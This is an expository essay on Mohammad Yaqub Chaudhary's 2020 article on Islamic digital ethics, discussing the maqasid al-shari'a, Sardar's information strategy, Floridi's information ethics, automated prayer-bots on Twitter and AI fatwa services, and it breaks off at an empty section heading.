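# Yaqub Chaudhary's "Initial Considerations for Islamic Digital Ethics" (2020)

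## The article, its author and the debate it entered

*Initial Considerations for Islamic Digital Ethics* (2020) is an article by Mohammad Yaqub Chaudhary, then at Cambridge Muslim College in England, published in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* (volume 33, number 4, pages 639–657). Digital ethics is the study of right and wrong in the making and use of computers, data and networks. Chaudhary considers its problems from within Islamic theology, law and thought about character. He writes that nobody has yet developed a broad philosophical framework for digital technology from an Islamic perspective, and he offers the article "in advance of" one.

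### The special issue

The article appeared in a special issue on intercultural digital ethics, the study of digital technology from the standpoint of different cultures and societies. The issue followed a symposium that the Digital Ethics Lab of the Oxford Internet Institute held at Exeter College, Oxford, in December 2019. Nikita Aggarwal, a doctoral candidate in law at Oxford and one of the symposium's four organisers, guest-edited the issue.

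Aggarwal (2020), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Intercultural Digital Ethics*, complains that "Western" perspectives, values and interests had often dominated the debate and excluded others. Her concern is partly about fairness and partly practical. Designers build norms into products that may then be used by people with different norms. A consent screen, for instance, is designed on the assumption that one person alone decides what happens to a piece of information. Where people think a family's affairs belong to the family, that decision isn't one person's to make. Aggarwal expects such conflicts to cause harm or lead people to reject the technology.

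Others had made the complaint before Aggarwal, who credits Soraj Hongladarom, Rafael Capurro and Charles Ess with founding work dating back to the late 1990s. She presents the special issue as a renewal of the field for an age of artificial intelligence and of computers built into everyday objects. Some contributors asked whether worldwide rules for AI could leave room for cultural difference, while others wrote about race and the legacy of colonial rule. Aggarwal groups Chaudhary's article with papers that drew on a particular culture, including one on privacy in Ubuntu, a communitarian moral philosophy of sub-Saharan Africa, and one on harmony in Chinese and Japanese thought. In *Intercultural Digital Ethics at the OII* (2020), Aggarwal and Floridi likewise name Islam, Ubuntu and Confucianism as perspectives that had received less attention in "Western" digital ethics.

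Chaudhary's subject was much wider than those of the papers alongside his. The Ubuntu paper applies one moral outlook to one problem, and Aggarwal can state in one sentence its thesis that privacy belongs to relationships as well as to individuals. For Chaudhary's paper she reports an aim, and adds that Islamic perspectives both agree with and depart from other work on digital ethics. Islamic Law Blog's *Islam and Data Science Roundup* (2020) listed the same point among his main conclusions. The point is not very informative without details of where and why Islamic perspectives differ, since any two moral traditions will agree on some things and differ on others.

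Classing Islam among "specific cultures" is also somewhat awkward. In *Digitalisation from an Islamic Perspective*, a later essay that draws on the article, Chaudhary describes Islam's universal teachings as a "supercultural system" under which many local cultures have grown. On that view, Islam is itself a candidate for the common ground that the issue's other contributors were looking for, on equal terms with human rights and secular philosophy.

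Luciano Floridi directed the Digital Ethics Lab and was the journal's editor in chief. His information ethics, a secular theory that everything that exists has some moral worth when seen as information, is the main point of comparison for an Islamic account. Chaudhary's references, as listed on the online philosophy archive PhilArchive, include ten works that Floridi wrote, co-wrote or edited.

### Chaudhary's background and the plan of the article

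Chaudhary came to theology with a background in electronic engineering and a doctorate in physics from Imperial College London. In 2016 he followed live as AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played the champion Lee Sedol. He saw the games as a turning point for AI with philosophical consequences. About a year later, a post at Cambridge Muslim College, with funding from the John Templeton Foundation, allowed him to work on science and theology together. He gave this account in *Interview with Founding Expert Yaqub Chaudhary*, from AI and Faith, a network of religious thinkers and technologists.

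Chaudhary's comments in the same interview help to explain his approach in the article. He says that too many people who discuss AI repeat its promoters' phrases because they lack the technical knowledge to see through them. In his view, the result is "ethics theatre", a show of principle with no effect on conduct. He wants religious writers to begin with what the technology is, where it came from and what its makers intended. He describes his own work as "preliminary intellectual groundwork".

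That priority shows in the article's abstract, where Chaudhary says that the missing framework must account for "the nature, exigencies and affordances" of digital technologies. Affordances are the actions that a thing makes possible or easy, and exigencies are the demands it places on people. A messaging app lets people forward a rumour to two hundred others in a second, and it requires them to stay reachable. A scholar who asks only whether a message is truthful will miss both the ease of forwarding it and the demand to stay reachable.

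Chaudhary begins with recent literature on Islam and the digital, and with a much older book by the writer Ziauddin Sardar. He then gives background on Islamic ethics and the range of ethical theories within it. He next discusses examples from contemporary Muslim life online, chosen for their underlying philosophical and theological problems. He had already written about one of these practices, the use of software that posts prayers automatically. He ends by discussing the "onlife", Floridi's word for a life in which online and offline can no longer be separated, and by comparing Islamic perspectives with other digital ethics.

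### The terms of Islamic ethics

A reader new to the subject needs to know half a dozen terms to follow this. The example of a trader who sells through a phone app can illustrate all of them.

Sharia is the guidance for human conduct that Muslims hold to come from God through the Qur'an and the Prophet's example. It includes the Qur'an's command to give honest weight, which binds a trader whether he uses scales or an app. Fiqh, Islamic jurisprudence, is the human effort to work out which acts are obligatory, recommended, permitted, discouraged or forbidden. Jurists have generally forbidden a merchant to sell a specific article that he does not yet own, so whether a trader may take payment before buying the stock is a question of fiqh. Rulings in fiqh are scholars' conclusions, and scholars may disagree.

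*Ilm al-akhlaq*, the science of character, studies the inner dispositions behind a person's actions. Two traders may both describe their goods accurately, one because he is honest and the other because he fears bad reviews. Fiqh would treat the two sales alike, but the science of character would distinguish between the traders. In his later essay, Chaudhary cites a saying of the Prophet that the honest merchant will be raised in the afterlife with the prophets, the truthful and the martyrs. He takes it as encouragement to go beyond what law and regulation require when using technology.

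Jurists also drew general principles from particular rulings. Legal maxims are short rules of this kind, such as the rule that harm must be removed, which supports a buyer's right to return defective goods. The *maqasid al-shari'a*, or objectives, are the purposes that jurists say the law serves, classically the protection of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. The ban on fraud, for example, protects property. Chaudhary traces the list to al-Ghazali, a theologian who died in 1111, but lists human dignity in place of lineage. The change matters because he invokes dignity against hidden data collection and intrusions on privacy, and lineage would have been a much weaker basis for those objections.

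*Ijtihad* is a qualified jurist's reasoning towards a ruling on a question that the sources do not settle directly. Suppose the trader starts selling swords that exist only in a video game. No verse of the Qur'an says whether such a sword is property, so a jurist must reason from what the sources do contain, perhaps with the help of the maxims and the objectives.

The same trader illustrates what Floridi means by the onlife. He works behind a physical counter, but his prices, customers and reputation depend on the app even when his phone is in his pocket. Floridi developed the idea through the Onlife Initiative, which the European Commission organised in 2012. Its manifesto, which PhilArchive lists among Chaudhary's sources, describes a blurring between reality and virtuality and between human, machine and nature, as well as a reversal from information scarcity to abundance. If that description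 is right, jurists can no longer treat the internet as a separate place with its own set of rules.

### Abdallah's use of the legal maxims

Ten years before Chaudhary's article, Salam Abdallah applied Islamic legal maxims to a dilemma about information technology in *Islamic ethics* (2010). Abdallah taught management information systems at Abu Dhabi University, and he wrote for ethicists who knew Aristotle and Descartes but had rarely looked at Islamic law. He introduced the sources of that law, then reasoned from the maxims to a moral judgement on a single scenario.

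A case of the same general type, though not Abdallah's own, shows how such reasoning can work. A technician repairing a colleague's computer finds signs that the colleague is selling customers' card numbers. The maxim that harm must be removed is a reason not to stay silent. The maxim that one may not remove a harm by an equal harm is a reason not to publish the colleague's whole mailbox. A third maxim, that a private harm may be tolerated to prevent a public one, permits some loss of the colleague's privacy. Together, the maxims support telling the employer enough to stop the sales and keeping quiet about the rest.

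Abdallah regards the system as a synthesis of three families of Western ethical theory, based on duty, consequences and virtue. The technician's case involves all three, since he has a duty to act, he weighs harms, and it matters whether he reports out of concern for the customers or out of spite. Abdallah adds that the method attends to both the individual and the community, and he recommends it to those who want universal ethical theories without "moral imperialism".

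One worked scenario shows that the maxims can produce an answer, but not how the method works when two competent jurists give priority to different maxims, the usual source of hard cases. The scenario also takes the technology as given. The technician asks what to do with what he has found, and no maxim leads him to ask why the company stores so many card numbers or why the software lets him read a colleague's files. Chaudhary's call for a framework that accounts for the nature of digital technology is directed at questions like these last two, and he had an older predecessor in raising them.

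### Sardar's information strategy

Sardar, a London writer on science and the future of Muslim societies, proposed a strategy for the twenty-first century in *Information and the Muslim World* (1988), a year before Tim Berners-Lee first proposed the World Wide Web. He regarded information as a commodity and a source of international power, and thought that those with access to it would rule those without it. He called this danger "information colonialism". More than thirty years later, the organisers of the Oxford symposium raised a similar concern when they asked contributors whether digital technologies represented a new form of colonialism.

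Sardar argued that Muslim countries faced a dilemma. They could adopt information technology from abroad, which he called "a compulsive, totalitarian technology", and become dependent in a new way, or they could ignore it "and leave their destiny in Western hands" (quoted in Tumin and Faizuddin, 2022, *Philosophical Framework of Digital Ethics from an Islamic Perspective*). They would lose control of their own affairs either way, so Sardar could not simply recommend the less harmful option.

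Sardar looked for a way between the two. Developing countries would have to use foreign technology for now, he argued, but they should use it for their own goals rather than its creators'. They should also build the means to generate their own information, train and honour information scientists, maintain their libraries, and exchange information with countries at a similar stage of development. This is a programme for ministries and librarians, and much of it would suit any poor country, as he intended.

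The programme was Islamic in the concepts that were to guide it. Tumin and Faizuddin count seven of these but list eight: the unity of God (*tawhid*), knowledge (*ilm*), wisdom (*hikmah*), justice (*adl*), consensus (*ijma*), consultation (*shura*), public interest (*istislah*) and the worldwide Muslim community (*ummah*). Sardar himself explains how all of these except wisdom are connected in a passage in *Islam, Postmodernism and Other Futures* (Sardar, Inayatullah and Boxwell, 2003), a selection of his writings. In his account, God is one, and from this follows the unity of humankind and of people with nature. Creation is a trust from God, and each person is a trustee (*khalifa*) who will answer for it in the hereafter. Trustees carry out the trust through knowledge and justice, which they pursue through consensus, consultation and the public interest.

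These concepts guide policy by raising questions. Sardar glosses *ilm* as "distributive knowledge", so a government that builds a national database but lets only its own officials search it fails to meet that standard, even if the technology works well. *Shura* would have required the government to consult the people whose records it holds. The concepts provide no way to resolve conflicts between them, for instance when a government has consulted the public and the public wants something unjust.

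According to Tumin and Faizuddin, Sardar held that information is never free of values but serves the worldview of the culture that produces it. This makes it harder to see how a country could escape the dilemma by taking over foreign technology and using it for its own ends. Sardar could reply that machines are distinct from their contents, so a country can fill imported machines with information it generates itself. His demand for home-grown information makes sense on that reading. But he also feared that those who controlled the technologies would reorder the world according to their ideology, which suggests that the machines are not neutral either.

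In his later essay, Chaudhary finds values and ideology at every level of digital technology, from programming languages and protocols to algorithms and user interfaces. On his account, a country that adopts this technology and changes only the content has accepted most of what Sardar warned against.

Sardar was not always so gloomy. In a 1992 essay, reprinted by Sardar and colleagues, he had great hopes for the compact disc. He blamed the *ulema*, the religious scholars, for reducing *ilm* from knowledge of every kind to religious knowledge. He also blamed them for setting conditions for *ijtihad* that hardly anyone could meet, such as knowing by heart at least 3,000 traditions of the Prophet with their chains of transmitters. A disc could hold all those texts. Scholars objected that a database does not teach anyone to interpret its contents, and Sardar answered that an "expert system",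 a program built on specialists' knowledge, would guide the user's judgement. Educated Muslims could then check what the *ulema* told them and reason for themselves.

This is an attractive proposal, but it is hard to reconcile with the 1988 book. Whoever writes the expert system decides which commentaries count and how to weigh them, so much of the authority that Sardar wanted to take from the scholars would pass to the programmers.

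By the time Chaudhary returned to Sardar's book, few governments anywhere could still choose to ignore information technology, so one side of the dilemma had more or less disappeared. Tumin and Faizuddin point to the Gulf states' huge investments in smart cities and other digital infrastructure. The remaining question is on what terms to adopt the technology. Chaudhary asks whether "the digital can be reimagined" to suit an Islamic vision of human, social and environmental flourishing. To answer that, one first has to know what this vision requires.

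## The argument from Islamic theology and law

In his later essay, Chaudhary writes that God commands the good and forbids the evil, and that Islam therefore makes "no separation between the moral and the lawful". "Lawful" here means what God permits, whether or not any state enforces it. Law in this sense forbids some acts, requires others, and recommends others without requiring them. For example, the Qur'an tells a lender to give a debtor in difficulty more time, and adds that cancelling the debt would be better. A lender who only grants the delay has still done his duty.

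The second premise is that God gave human beings intellect, which sets them apart from the rest of creation and enables them to dominate it, and that revelation directs and restrains this power. Chaudhary cites Qur'an 55:7–9, in which God establishes a balance, the *mizan*, and forbids people to transgress it. He understands this as a balance between nature, humanity and ultimate reality. He regards people as God's stewards, as Sardar does, and takes this to mean that they must work to improve the quality of all life on earth and will answer for the long-range effects of their actions. An engineer who designs a phone with a battery that nobody can replace will therefore answer to God for the discarded phones, even if customers were satisfied and regulators approved.

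It is less clear how this applies to unintended harm. In *An Islamic Perspective on Ethical Considerations for AI-Powered Exploitation of Space, Time*, a text adapted from a workshop talk, Chaudhary explains that Islamic law permits whatever no text commands or forbids, and that the person's intention then matters most. He adds that complex technologies set off chains of unintended consequences even when everyone means well. If intention settles the matter, a well-meaning engineer has little to answer for. But Chaudhary also quotes there a saying of the Prophet that God loves to see people perfect any task they undertake, which suggests that meaning well is not enough. An engineer who knows that governments often use tools like hers for surveillance, and never checks whether hers could be used this way, hasn't done the task well.

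### Corporate principles and profit

Chaudhary bases his criticism of corporate ethics on the first premise. He argues that in a secular society, a company can legally do what most civilisations in history would have called immoral. He concludes that this "effectively nullifies" the value of its ethical principles, because the company can drop them when they threaten profit or market share. He thinks regulation doesn't solve the problem, since companies find ways around it. Muslims, by contrast, remain bound by religious guidance whether or not following it is profitable.

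Suppose a company promises not to use children's data for advertising, in a country where such use is legal. A competitor uses such data and takes some of the company's revenue. The company's managers can then withdraw the promise by publishing a new privacy policy, and no outside authority will stop them.

Commercial pressure also affects which principles a company adopts. In the workshop talk, Chaudhary observes that AI ethics has favoured concepts that engineers can turn into technical fixes over care, mercy, balance and probity. A company can measure whether its hiring software rejects men and women at the same rate, but it has no comparable test for mercy. In *The Future and the Artificial*, Chaudhary (2024) similarly asks whose interests the makers of AI "assistants" designed them to serve.

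Much of this diagnosis does not require theology. Chaudhary's reference list on PhilArchive includes a 2019 article in which Floridi warns of "ethics shopping", choosing principles to fit what one already does, and "ethics bluewashing", making a show of being ethical. Chaudhary adds the explanation that companies behave this way because secular society has separated law from morality.

Chaudhary's explanation is weaker than his diagnosis. One of his examples is Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and reduce their pollution only while it lasted. Volkswagen put profit before principle, but it also broke the law and paid heavy penalties, so the case doesn't illustrate a gap between law and principle. Chaudhary also compares Islamic law as believers ought to follow it with secular law as companies treat it in practice. Muslims have looked for ways around rules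 too. For example, a lender who may not charge interest can sell the borrower a piece of cloth on credit for 110 coins and immediately buy it back for 100 in cash, which leaves the borrower with 100 coins and a debt of 110. Jurists disagreed over whether such arrangements were valid.

A Muslim manager has a reason to keep the promise about children's data, and that reason holds however far revenue falls. But he may still break the promise, and a secular manager who thinks promises are binding also has such a reason.

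### How a jurist applies the objectives

Jurists still have to work out what God's commands require of a technology that no text mentions. They look first for a specific text, but, as *Normative account of Islamic bioethics in end-of-life care* notes, such texts offer limited guidance on new questions. Medical ethicists have described the next steps most fully. *Islamic Perspectives on Polygenic Testing and Selection of IVF Embryos (PGT-P)* treats the legal maxims as the jurist's method for reaching the objectives of Islamic law, and adds an assessment of benefits and harms. Five maxims have special standing: intention determines how to judge an act, doubt does not override certainty, hardship calls for relief, harm must be removed, and custom has authority.

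The objectives also have an order of priority. Mohammed (2024), in *A scientometric study of Maqasid al-shariah research*, describes three tiers (necessities, needs and luxuries) and places the five classical objectives in the first.

Suppose a woman asks a jurist whether she may put cameras in her elderly father's flat, with software that calls her if he falls. The jurist can start from the Qur'an's prohibition of spying, though the purpose here is rescue. Protecting life is a reason to allow the system, and the father's dignity is a reason against it. Detecting a fall serves a necessity, but being able to look in on him at any hour is at best a convenience for the daughter. The jurist also needs to know whether the software stores pictures and whether the manufacturer can see them. If a sensor in the floor detects falls just as well, he can permit the sensor and refuse the cameras. Tumin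 and Faizuddin cite Amana Raquib, who has written an objectives-based ethics of technology, for the general point that sound *ijtihad* requires understanding the technical context.

Chaudhary's list replaces lineage with dignity, so it supports the father's complaint better than the classical list does. Mohammed reports a less drastic change, in which some scholars keep all five classical items and add honour as a sixth.

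A court cannot yet enforce even a well-reasoned answer of this kind. *Deepfake-induced harm and AI accountability* (2026) describes the objectives as guiding principles that usually need a statute or a collective fatwa (a joint ruling by a body of jurists) before they have legal force. For example, protecting honour is a reason to make people pay for the moral harm their deepfakes cause, but it does not specify who should pay or how much. As of 2026, no collective fatwa had addressed the question.

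### Property under digital control

A jurist can manage the case of the cameras because he knows what he is protecting. Chaudhary's more troubling claim is that digital transformation "is changing the very meaning" of the things the objectives protect. His fullest example is property. He mentions digital currencies and assets, then quotes a forecast that three practices will spread from virtual goods to physical ones: software locks on what buyers may do with a product, constant surveillance of customers, and personalized prices.

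Suppose a courier buys an electric van outright. A year later, the manufacturer sends a software update that switches off fast charging unless he pays a monthly fee. The manufacturer sets the fee using the van's record of his journeys, so the busiest couriers pay the most.

A jurist can't tell from the instruction to protect property whether to support the courier or the manufacturer. The courier says he bought the van. The manufacturer says the courier bought the metal and the battery, along with a licence to use software that the company still owns. Both want the jurist to protect their property, but they disagree about who owns the fast charging. This question hardly arose when sellers lost all control of a van at the moment of sale.

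The more specific rules of classical fiqh offer more help. They distinguish sale, which transfers a thing together with its uses, from hire, which transfers only the use, for an agreed period and fee. The van fits neither category well. The courier bears an owner's risks, since he takes the loss if the van is stolen or wears out, but the manufacturer keeps a lessor's control and can raise its charges. A jurist could also object that the parties to a sale must know the price when they make the contract, though the manufacturer can meet that objection by publishing a scale of charges in the small print. Once every manufacturer sells vans this way, the maxim that custom has authority begins to favour the industry, because the practice shapes what buyers can claim to have expected.

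Chaudhary connects the change in property with two other objectives, protecting the intellect and protecting human dignity. He argues that sellers now target the buyer's intellect through "vast asymmetries of information" and the power to design the terms of a transaction alone, and that hidden data collection disregards human dignity. The manufacturer knows which mornings the courier has a full load and a flat battery, and can make its offer then, with a large button for "yes". The exchange is formally voluntary because the courier agrees, but a jurist who considers only who owns what will miss how the company obtained his agreement.

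Tumin and Faizuddin warn that "naive application" of the maxims and objectives can produce temporary solutions that leave deeper issues untouched. A ruling against the monthly fee could be one such solution, because the manufacturer might then sell the van for less and lease the battery, keeping the same control. Tumin and Faizuddin think the objectives are easier to apply to the environmental harms of digital infrastructure, which are more familiar.

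Tumin and Faizuddin warn about naive application, and Chaudhary suggests something similar when he finds that a philosophical framework is still missing, ten years after Abdallah applied the maxims and five years after Raquib's book. Presumably he thought that both works left something important undone. In his later essay he uses the objectives to identify kinds of harm and doesn't derive rulings from them.

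A more lasting remedy might follow from Chaudhary's 2024 essay, where he says that a good future with AI is one in which individuals and communities can refuse it without disadvantage. Applied to the van, this would mean that the courier could decline the update and keep the vehicle he paid for. Manufacturers would have to design vans that allow this, and leasing the battery would not exempt them if the lease gave the company the same power.

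### God or being as the source of value

Information ethics offers a different basis for criticising the manufacturer. Tumin and Faizuddin call it ontocentric, because it centres value on being itself, and call Islam theocentric, because it centres value on God. Floridi develops the theory at length in *The Ethics of Information* (2013), which PhilArchive lists among Chaudhary's sources. He argues that everything that exists has some worth, which gives it a small claim to respect that weightier claims can override. On his view, damaging a thing can wrong the thing itself, even if no person or animal minds.

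Floridi's and Chaudhary's views both impose duties that go beyond human interests. Suppose a company wants to drain a marsh to build a data centre, and nobody lives near the marsh or would miss it. Floridi can still object that the marsh has some worth of its own, and Chaudhary can still object that it is part of a balance God established and that the company holds it in trust.

Floridi's theory and a theocentric view differ on the worth of things that people make. In his 2024 essay, Chaudhary retells the Qur'anic story of the golden calf, which the people of Moses cast from their own valuables and worshipped because it seemed to make a lowing sound. He compares it with AI systems built from humanity's writing and art, which some people now venerate. In the Qur'an, Moses burns the calf and scatters the remains in the sea. On Floridi's theory, the calf has some claim against this treatment,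 though no doubt a weak one. On a theocentric view, a thing's worth depends on its relation to God, and people were worshipping the calf in God's place.

Each view has a difficulty that the other avoids. Floridi has to explain why a thing should have any claim on us merely because it exists, and many readers will find this idea hard to accept. A Muslim can answer that God made the marsh and entrusted it to people, but this answer will persuade only those who believe it. Tumin and Faizuddin expect fruitful dialogue between the two traditions but allow that some tensions may be impossible to resolve.

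### The openness of the objectives

Some critics think a jurist can make the objectives support almost any conclusion. Mohammed reports complaints that the approach is subjective and lacks a rigorous method, and that jurists have used it to justify government policies in the name of the public interest. Some conservative scholars reject it as a departure from traditional teaching. Abdul Hamid (2020), in *Is Maqāṣīd al-Sharī’a Sufficient?*, recounts how Malaysia's Pakatan Harapan government made the objectives a precept of its Islamic agenda during its 22 months in office. He gives the approach some credit for freeing Islam from excessive legalism, but argues that its supporters may have overlooked a more urgent need for a framework based on morality.

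Two Muslim writers on digital ethics treat privacy very differently. Chaudhary condemns intrusion into private life as an offence against dignity. The Tehran philosopher Ayatollahy (2020), in *Characteristics of an Islamic View of Cyber-Ethics*, argues that privacy must not protect what destroys a person's spiritual life, and that someone who shows sexual images online loses its protection. A jurist could defend Chaudhary's position by appeal to dignity and Ayatollahy's by appeal to religion. Chaudhary's list contains both, so it doesn't settle the disagreement. *Justification for requiring disclosure of diagnoses and prognoses to dying patients* points out that Muslims have no supreme juristic authority, and that differing interpretations have produced contradictory answers in medical ethics.

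Defenders can reply that the objectives rest on revelation and not on human desires, as *An Overview on the Alignment of Radiation Protection in Computed Tomography* puts it. That excludes some candidates, such as the growth of advertising revenue. But it doesn't settle which objectives belong on the list, as Chaudhary shows by replacing lineage with dignity, or determine how to weigh one against another.

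Rules of priority are somewhat more useful. Jurists rank necessities above conveniences and preventing harm above obtaining benefits. These rules dealt with the daughter's wish to look in on her father. They help less when a government wants face recognition to catch murderers and a minority fears that the police will use it for persecution, since both sides want to prevent a grave harm.

In his workshop talk, Chaudhary says that revelation and the four schools of Islamic law provide guidance for correct action "in every possible circumstance", and he presents this as an advantage over secular ethics. The four schools, however, often disagree with one another. Secular principles such as fairness and autonomy are open to interpretation too, but using this to defend Chaudhary weakens his claim of an advantage.

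Ayatollahy makes the most practical suggestion, that religious scholars should exercise *ijtihad* on digital questions together with technologists, lawyers and philosophers. A jurist on such a panel would have to defend his weighing of the objectives to people who know how the system works. The panel could still be wrong, and the government that wants the cameras might choose its members. The objection therefore remains serious for anyone who expects to derive rulings from the objectives. It is weaker against Chaudhary's own use of them, because a list can help people notice neglected harms without determining what to do about each one.

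### Disagreement about divine command

Classical schools of theology disagreed about how to interpret the premise that God commands the good. The Ash'aris held that the good is simply whatever God commands, while the Mu'tazilis held that God commands certain acts because they are already good. Ayatollahy explains that if God's command is the only standard, it is hard to see what people add when they call God good, and that if the standard is independent of God, it seems to limit his power.

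Tumin and Faizuddin present the first view as the Muslim position, and write that no good or evil exists apart from what God commanded and prohibited. Ayatollahy disagrees and claims a middle way for Shia thought. He holds that acts are good or bad in themselves and that people can often use reason to tell which. In his view, people still need revelation because they cannot foresee all the consequences of what they do. He points to the environmental damage that science and industry caused in the twentieth century, which few people considered when the century began.

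Ash'aris and Mu'tazilis can often reach the same ruling in practice. This is a reply to critics who may say that an Islamic digital ethics cannot rest on a premise that Muslims understand in incompatible ways. An Ash'ari jurist can condemn the courier's monthly fee because the Qur'an requires trade to take place by mutual consent. A Mu'tazili can cite the same verse and add that reason alone is enough to show that taking advantage of a man's flat battery is wrong. Al-Ghazali, to whom Chaudhary traces the five objectives, was an Ash'ari, and he inferred them from what the revealed law protects. Kevin Reinhart, in a 1983 article that PhilArchive lists among Chaudhary's sources, argues that law is more basic to Islamic ethics than theology or philosophy. If he is right, jurists can do their work without waiting for theologians to agree.

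The dispute matters more for Chaudhary's criticism of secular society. He complains that secular law allows conduct that most civilisations would have considered immoral. This complaint assumes that people without the Qur'an can recognise wrongdoing. Ayatollahy can easily accept that assumption, and he expects Islamic and secular codes for the internet to agree in many cases. An Ash'ari needs a further explanation, and could argue that widely shared moral judgements may come from earlier revelations, since according to the Qur'an God sent a messenger to every nation.

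The two views still give a Muslim engineer different things to say to an atheist colleague working on the van. If Ayatollahy is right, they can reason together about whether the fee is unjust. On the strict command view, she can show him that the fee harms couriers, but she knows that it is wrong to harm them only because God has said so.

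## The argument from digital practice: worship, character and the self

Chaudhary also argues from what Muslims already do online. The best documented example is a group of services that automatically post Islamic prayers from people's social media accounts. Öhman, Gorwa and Floridi (2019) were the first to study them on a large scale, in *Prayer-Bots and Religious Worship on Twitter*.

### Automated prayers on Twitter

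The service they measured, Du3a.org, takes its name from *dua*, a personal request to God. Muslims make such requests in addition to the five required daily prayers, which the apps do not replace. A visitor presses a button and gives the site permission to use his Twitter account. A few hours later, the site begins posting short supplications in his name, each with a link to Du3a.org.

Öhman and colleagues used the link to count the posts through Twitter's live data feed. They collected 3.8 million in 48 hours in June 2018, or 1.9 million a day, though they write of "millions of tweets daily" in their abstract. For comparison, they cite an estimate that automated accounts posted at most 3.8 million political tweets in the week before the 2016 American election. Another team collected 205,000 tweets with the hashtag #egypt on the day Egypt's President Mubarak resigned in 2011.

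In 2017 Matthew Rothenberg, who runs a website that tracks emoji, found that the recycling symbol had become the third most popular emoji on Twitter because Du3a was adding it to every prayer. Hardly anyone outside the Muslim community had noticed the posts, partly because they had no hashtags.

There were far fewer users than posts. Du3a was posting about once an hour from each account, so about 80,000 accounts could have produced all the posts. Roughly half the users gave their location as Saudi Arabia or Egypt. Öhman and colleagues read a few dozen accounts closely and found that most seemed to belong to ordinary people, whose own photos and comments appeared between the automated prayers. They also found at least ten similar sites. One of these, Athantweets, charged about $27 a year to let users choose their supplications, match the posts to local prayer times and hide the link that showed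 the posts were automated.

The researchers did not interview users, and they say it is too soon to explain what the apps mean to the people who use them. One account's stated purpose was to pray for the owner's brother.

### What an act of worship requires

Chaudhary replied in the same issue of *Minds and Machines* with *Delegating Religious Practices to Autonomous Machines* (2019), which PhilArchive lists among the sources of his 2020 article. Tumin and Faizuddin, who cite both sides of the exchange, say the apps raise questions including what "computational worship" could mean, whether a person has a digital self, and what kind of agent a program is when it acts in the world.

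In his later essay, Chaudhary writes that God is concerned with the quality of good actions and intentions, not their quantity, a standard that can be applied to the apps. He cites Qur'an 67:2, where God creates death and life to test which people are best in deed. The Arabic word for this excellence is *ihsan*, which a well-known saying of the Prophet explains as worshipping God as though you see him, since he sees you even if you do not see him. In his workshop talk, Chaudhary likewise says that the quality of an action depends on consciousness of God and sincerity.

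By this standard, the apps achieve very little. An account that posts 24 supplications a day greatly increases their quantity, but its owner is asleep for about a third of them and so isn't conscious of God when they appear.

A defender of the apps could answer that the user formed his intention when he subscribed. Muslims accept that some good deeds continue without the doer's attention. A woman who pays for a village well does not think of God each time someone draws water, yet Muslims believe her reward continues even after her death. Öhman and colleagues cite a saying of the Prophet that names three things that can still benefit the dead: the continuing effects of charity, knowledge that later generations use, and virtuous descendants who pray for them.

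Much therefore depends on whether an automated post is more like the well or the prayer. The well does good because villagers drink from it. A supplication on Twitter does good in a similar way if a stranger reads it and is moved to pray, and it hardly matters what sent it. But posts that went unnoticed for years may not have many readers. A supplication is also a request to God, which seems to require someone to make it. The app is easier to defend if the user sees the post in his own feed, stops, and says the words himself, but then the app has only reminded him to pray.

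### Prayers and records after death

Some of the services promise to keep posting after the user dies. One, Zad-Muslim, invites people to register so that their account "would tweet now and after you die". Twitter's policy at the time was to remove accounts after some months of inactivity, but an account that keeps posting prayers never becomes inactive. Öhman and colleagues hypothesise that users may hope to improve their standing before the final judgement. The main evidence for this is the services' advertising.

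Chaudhary's references on PhilArchive include two papers by Öhman and Floridi about businesses that deal in the online remains of the dead. In one, they propose using the conventions for archaeological exhibitions as a basis for regulating these businesses. A museum has to treat human remains with respect even though the dead person will never know. Muslims have a further reason for concern because they believe that the dead can still gain or lose. Chaudhary writes that the good and bad of the footprints people leave behind accrue to them in the afterlife, according to their original intention.

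Suppose a man subscribes to a prayer app and dies, and ten years later the app's new owner uses its access to his account to advertise gambling. On Chaudhary's principle, the man will not be accountable for the advertisements, because he never intended them. But the principle also leaves it unclear why he should benefit from tens of thousands of prayers when he formed only one intention.

Tumin and Faizuddin also mention digital "records of deeds". The phrase recalls the Muslim belief that angels write down what each person does, for use on the Day of Judgement. A social media company also keeps a detailed record, but it cannot reliably tell a sincere supplication from a scheduled one. Chaudhary told AI and Faith that digital systems hollow out human nature and keep only what they can measure, such as behaviour, preferences and purchases.

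Data about a believer's worship can expose them to harm even if it doesn't record their sincerity. In his workshop talk, Chaudhary cites research showing that location data can identify Muslim taxi drivers with high accuracy because they regularly pause at prayer times. He fears that governments and businesses will use such data for surveillance and discrimination. The drivers never told anyone their religion, and they could hide it only by praying at the wrong time or driving irregularly.

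### Fatwas and a robot citizen

Tumin and Faizuddin's abstract closely follows Chaudhary's, although they cite only his 2019 reply. They mention two further cases, one of which is an AI service in Dubai that issues fatwas, or answers to questions of religious law. According to *Chat GPMufti*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Dubai's Islamic affairs department set up the service in 2019, Egypt announced a similar project in 2020, and Iran's largest seminary formed a partnership with an AI research centre. The institute describes their success as mixed. *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* reports that more and more Muslims also put such questions to general chatbots.

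Tumin and Faizuddin say only that the Dubai service raises concerns about the direction of religious scholarship. One concern is accuracy, which researchers can test by comparing a program's answers with those of scholars. Another is responsibility. If a woman asks whether she may skip the Ramadan fast because of her medicine, a good scholar will ask when she takes it and what her doctor says. He believes that he will answer to God if he misleads her. A program might ask the same questions and give the right answer more often than a tired scholar, but it is not accountable to God. Anyone who thinks a fatwa is an act of a scholar's conscience, and not just information about the law, will want to know whose conscience is behind the program's answer.

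The other case is Sophia, a humanlike robot that Saudi Arabia declared its first "robotic citizen". Tumin and Faizuddin find this odd in a state that bases its legitimacy on an interpretation of Islamic monotheism. They note that Ben Goertzel, one of the robot's developers, belonged to a group called the Order of Cosmic Engineers, and they wonder whether Sophia is a kind of idol for transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits through technology. One engineer's membership of a group is weak evidence for this. They also mention a more ordinary motive, the Saudi government's wish to draw attention to its investments in technology.

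Sophia is more useful as an example of a machine that appears to act for itself. In his 2024 essay, Chaudhary retells the Qur'anic story of Pharaoh's sorcerers, who seemed to turn staffs and ropes into living snakes. He thinks AI engineers create a similar illusion, because the audience sees something that seems alive but not the computing infrastructure and human labour behind it. On this view, people who debate whether a robot deserves citizenship should be asking who controls it. The prayer apps are a simpler case, since nobody supposes that the software itself prays, and so no one is praying at three in the morning unless the user is.

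### Two ways of forming a person

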